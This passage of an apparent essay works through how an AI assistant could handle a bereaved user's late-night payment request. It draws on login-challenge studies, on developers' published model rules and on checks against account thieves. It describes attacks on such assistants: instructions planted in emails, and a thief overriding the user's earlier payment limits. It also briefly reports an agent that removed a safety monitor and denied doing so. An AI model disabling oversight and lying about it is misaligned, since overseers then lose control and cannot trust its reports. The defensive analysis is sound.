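The strongest common method was a prompt on a registered phone, where the user taps "Yes" to approve the login. It stopped 99 percent of phishing-based attempts and 90 percent of targeted ones, compared with 96 and 76 percent for a code sent by text message. Questions about facts did much worse against phishing, probably because phishing pages collect the answers along with the password. Asking for the registered phone number stopped 26 percent of phishing-based attempts, and asking where the owner had last logged in stopped 10 percent.

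But owners often failed at first too. Only 47.8 percent of challenged logins succeeded in the same session. Within a week, 97.3 percent of users had got in, slightly more than the 95.8 percent for logins that required only a password. The same-session figure may be a little too low for owners, because the sample probably includes some hijackers.

Combining Doerfler and colleagues' two sets of results, which they do not do themselves, shows how much a pass or a failure proves. The table compares phishers with users who logged in from a new device or network. Users who gave up or chose another method count as failing.

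| Challenge | Phishers who passed | Users on a new device who passed | A pass multiplies the odds of the owner by | A failure multiplies the odds of a phisher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a registered phone | 1% | 38% | 38 | 1.6 |
| Code by text message | 4% | 62% | 16 | 2.5 |
| Naming the registered email address | 32% | 66% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Naming the registered phone number | 74% | 65% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
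| Naming the last login location | 90% | 77% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The ratios are rough, since they compare different samples and the 1 percent is rounded. But passing a device check is good evidence that the user is the owner, while failing one is only weak evidence of a thief. In the earlier worked example, the odds were 50 to 1 that the user was Maria after a login from her new phone. Entering a texted code would raise them to nearly 800 to 1, and failing to do so would still leave them at about 20 to 1. A failed check is therefore a reason to delay the payment and offer another way to confirm it, but a poor reason to lock her account.

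The last two rows show why quizzing users is risky. Phishers knew the registered phone number and the last login location slightly more often than owners could supply them, so a correct answer was no evidence that the user was the owner. A thief inside an assistant account can do even better, because if the assistant asks for the name of Maria's brother or the town where she trained, the answer may be somewhere in fourteen months of conversation.

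Most failures on the phone prompt came from people who gave up or chose another method. Of those who responded to it, 87 percent passed. Maria may also have to give up or choose another method if her old phone is at home. Google's system also chose the strongest challenge that the owner should be able to pass, and failing it did not unlock an easier one. This stops a thief from trying challenges until he finds an easy one, but it can lock an owner out until she gets back to a familiar device or network. Many of the 97 percent may have got in that way, but that doesn't help somebody who is abroad until after a funeral.

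Preparation makes real users much more likely to pass an identity check. People who had already turned on two-factor authentication, which routinely asks for a second proof of identity, succeeded in the same session 88.2 percent of the time. An assistant could ask Maria to choose two ways of confirming large payments when she first connects her bank account, and remind her of them before a trip. A second channel helps only if she still uses it. Only 5 percent of users on a new device passed a check that sent a code to their backup email address, compared with 8 percent of phishers.

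The data are from 2017 and 2018, and both phones and phishing have changed since, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The results also don't cover the case where a partner has Maria's phone.

### What the developers' published rules settle

The rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models agree most clearly on instructions inside documents. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in an email or search result as information, not orders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives no authority to quoted text or tool results unless someone with authority has delegated it. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, including on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October revision with an earlier version and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

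Under either set of rules, the assistant should tell Maria about an email that asks for 4,000 euros. The exception for delegation is harder to apply. When she says "work through my inbox", she delegates something, but the general rule doesn't specify whether that includes paying a bill or only sorting it.

Anthropic accepts that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, and suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. In Maria's case, most of a thousand people sending her three requests are probably account owners, and confirming the payment takes them little effort while stopping many of the thieves. But the exercise requires some idea of how many of the thousand are thieves, and a model that receives no login data can only guess. In August, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported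 premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), but an assistant usually has no way to check a statement that somebody's brother has died.

OpenAI's ranking has another gap. The 2025 version defines a user as someone who uses the product, so a thief in Maria's account has a user's authority. A later instruction also replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If Maria wrote in the spring that any payment above 500 euros must wait three days, a thief could override that rule by writing "skip the wait this time". Such a waiting period is dependable only if ordinary software enforces it outside the model.

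Anthropic asks Claude to be more careful with requests that loosen its behaviour than with requests for more caution. Maria's assistant could therefore accept "don't send any money this week" without checking who wrote it. But some requests that sound cautious would lock the owner out. A thief might write "from now on, only act if I give this code word" and choose a word Maria doesn't know. The assistant can immediately accept a limit on its own actions, but it should verify who is asking before it changes who can lift that limit.

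The two companies also agree that actions which are hard to undo need extra care. Anthropic thinks stopping for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Until then, it wants Claude to keep working where it can and to make its choices reversible. OpenAI's 2025 examples of effects that are hard to reverse are deleting a file and sending an email. The email example is relevant to Maria because her assistant might withdraw her applications that way.

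Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the October version expands OpenAI's guidance on side effects. Mowshowitz points out that it also moves the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level, which users cannot override, to a level where they can override it explicitly. Maria's history therefore doesn't count as permission to drop the rule, which helps protect her when her bereavement makes a request look reasonable. But anyone typing in her account can still ask to turn the rule off.

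The new version addresses choices that a user may regret. GPT, OpenAI's name for the model, should check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection, and may raise consequences she has overlooked. But it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as her decision. Maria's assistant may therefore ask whether she would rather pause her applications, but it may not keep them active against her wishes because it thinks she will want to teach again by spring. How many times it may ask is left to judgement, and I would set the limit at one.

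Published rules are also only targets. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, concludes that only practical use can show how closely they do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI disclosed a week before the new version came out that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. This incident is a good reason to put the final check on a payment outside the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations, and having application code check each action against what the logged-in user may do.

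### Maria's requests, one by one

Maria's first message doesn't mention her brother, so the assistant shouldn't guess that someone has died. It can start on the requests and ask whether she needs anything else tonight. If she then writes that her brother has died, it should offer condolences and help with travel at once. Condolences and a flight search do no harm even if a thief is using her account. Booking a room on her saved card costs money, but the assistant can choose one with free cancellation.

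The assistant pauses its work on the course applications and does not withdraw them. It stops the reminders, drafts the withdrawal messages and looks up the next deadline. An application can lapse if nobody acts by then, and the pause would have the same effect as a withdrawal. The assistant must also tell Maria plainly that it has paused the applications, since she asked for something else. If she replies that she wants to withdraw, she can confirm that in the same step as the payment, with each item listed separately. A thief gains little from a withdrawal unless it brings a refund, but a vindictive former partner might want the applications withdrawn.

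The assistant cancels the subscriptions that Maria can restart on the same terms and sends any refund only to the card that paid. It should leave a few others until last and tell her why. Cancelling cloud storage might delete photographs of her brother, cancelling her mobile contract could cut off the number she needs to confirm the payment, and an old price may no longer be available if she comes back.

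The assistant prepares the transfer and sends the confirmation through a channel Maria registered before the trip. If she moved her old SIM card to the new phone, a text or call from the bank will reach her. Otherwise, she may have a security key with her, or she can call the bank on the number printed on her card.

Her confirmation doesn't show who owns the account, so she or the assistant should also check the account number with the undertaker, using a phone number from a source independent of the bill. At 3 a.m. this may have to wait until the office opens, but the undertaker is unlikely to need the money before then.

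If Maria can't confirm in time, the assistant should look for another way to arrange the funeral. It could draft a message asking the undertaker for another day, or a relative could pay directly. A relative whom Maria named in advance might also be able to vouch that she is abroad, but shouldn't be able to approve a payment for her. The assistant should ask Maria before contacting anyone, in case that relative is the person she is avoiding.

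The same plan produces different results for the seven causes:

| Cause | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Changed circumstances | Maria confirms, the undertaker gets the money, and her applications stay open until she decides |
| Changed mind | She confirms the deposit on the flat and withdraws her applications in the same step |
| Deceived or coerced | She can pass the identity check, so only the check on the payee, a specific scam warning or a delay may help |
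| Her sister is typing | Maria receives the confirmation and decides |
| Thief | The payment stops unless the thief controls the second channel; Maria can restore the rest |
| Text in an email | Maria disowns the requests when the assistant asks, and nothing happens |
| Outdated memory | She confirms the payment if it is still unusual, and corrects the profile |

This approach is still weakest against deception and coercion. When a user asks to send money to free someone from custody, the assistant should add a warning about people posing as officials and suggest calling the consulate. If it has reason to fear that someone with the user is forcing the payment, applying a routine limit on new payees is safer than asking about threats.

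### Wording that does not ask for proof of grief

Asking Maria for a death certificate would hurt her and achieve little. She may not have one for days, a thief could forge one, and even a real one wouldn't show that Maria is the person typing. The assistant should explain that it is checking because the payment is large and the payee is new, since both reasons are true and apply to everyone.

| Moment | Possible wording |
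|---|---|
| First reply | "I've cancelled the subscriptions you can restart later. I've paused your course applications rather than withdrawing them, and nothing is due before the 20th. The payment is ready. It's a large amount to someone new, so it needs your approval in your banking app. Is there anything else you need tonight?" |
| After she mentions her brother | "I'm so sorry about your brother. You don't have to explain anything. Shall I look for somewhere to stay while the payment waits for your approval?" |
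| Confirmation on the other channel | "Approve 4,000 euros to this payee? The request came at 3:02 a.m. from a new phone abroad. If it wasn't you, choose No. Never read a code out to anyone, even if they say they're from your bank." |
| She can't confirm | "I can't send it without that approval, but I'll keep it ready. You can also call the number on your bank card. Would it help if I drafted a note asking the undertaker for another day?" |
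| She still wants to withdraw | "All right. I've listed the applications next to the payment so that you can approve both together." |

The confirmation message gives the time, device and place because these details may help the user spot an attack. Doerfler and colleagues suspect that phone prompts worked better than texted codes partly because the prompt described the device and location behind the login, while the text contained only a code. They also cite an experiment by Siadati and colleagues in which half the participants gave a texted code to someone who tricked them, but only 8 percent did when the message had a better warning.

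Some phrases do harm without adding any security. Saying "This isn't like you" implies to a grieving woman that she is behaving wrongly, and reveals to a thief that the request doesn't match her profile. Saying "We've detected suspicious activity" accuses her before anyone knows the cause. Asking "Can you prove it?" prompts an explanation, which a thief can supply as well as she can.

### What to remember afterwards

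The assistant should record what happened without treating one night's behavior as a lasting change in the user's personality. The time periods below are suggestions that a company would need to test.

| Matter | What to store | How long |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | Maria approved this payment, on this date, through this channel | As long as the payment record; it does not approve later payments |
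| Teaching | She asked to drop her applications, and the assistant paused or withdrew them | Until the next relevant deadline, when the assistant asks once |
| Travel | She is away from home | Until she returns, or 30 days |
| Subscriptions | What the assistant cancelled, and how to restart it | Until the last restart date |
| Her brother's death | Nothing, unless she agrees | Until she removes it |
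| The failed or passed checks | An entry in the company's security log, outside her profile | A fixed period, such as 90 days |

The assistant should not store guesses such as "impulsive", "vulnerable" or "no longer careful with money". If nobody confirms who was typing, the assistant should quarantine the claims made about Maria that night. CAPTURE's 14-day limit would be short for someone who has just lost a brother, so the assistant could keep the claims in quarantine until she next discusses her plans.

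The assistant has good reason to remember the death if Maria agrees, since doing so could stop it from suggesting a birthday present for her brother in the spring. It should wait until after the first night to offer, in words such as "Would you like me to remember this, so that you don't have to tell me again?"

Stored information isn't suitable for every message. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the October Model Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. Similarly, a message asking Maria's college for more time should refer to "personal reasons" unless she chooses to say more. Mowshowitz summarises the wider guidance as using context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of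 a request.

Maria should be able to see each entry with its source and date, and correct it in ordinary words. If she writes "I only paused teaching, I haven't given it up", the assistant should correct the entry and revisit anything it inferred from the old version, such as a new savings target. Deleting the note about her brother should also delete any summary that repeats it.

Some corrections need more proof than others. Maria can remove a private detail at once, because delay would only expose it for longer. Adding a trusted payee or changing the channel for confirmations should require the same check as a large payment, since a thief could otherwise edit the profile first and then ask for the money. The assistant should send notice of such a change to both the old and new channels, so Maria can reverse it if she didn't make it.
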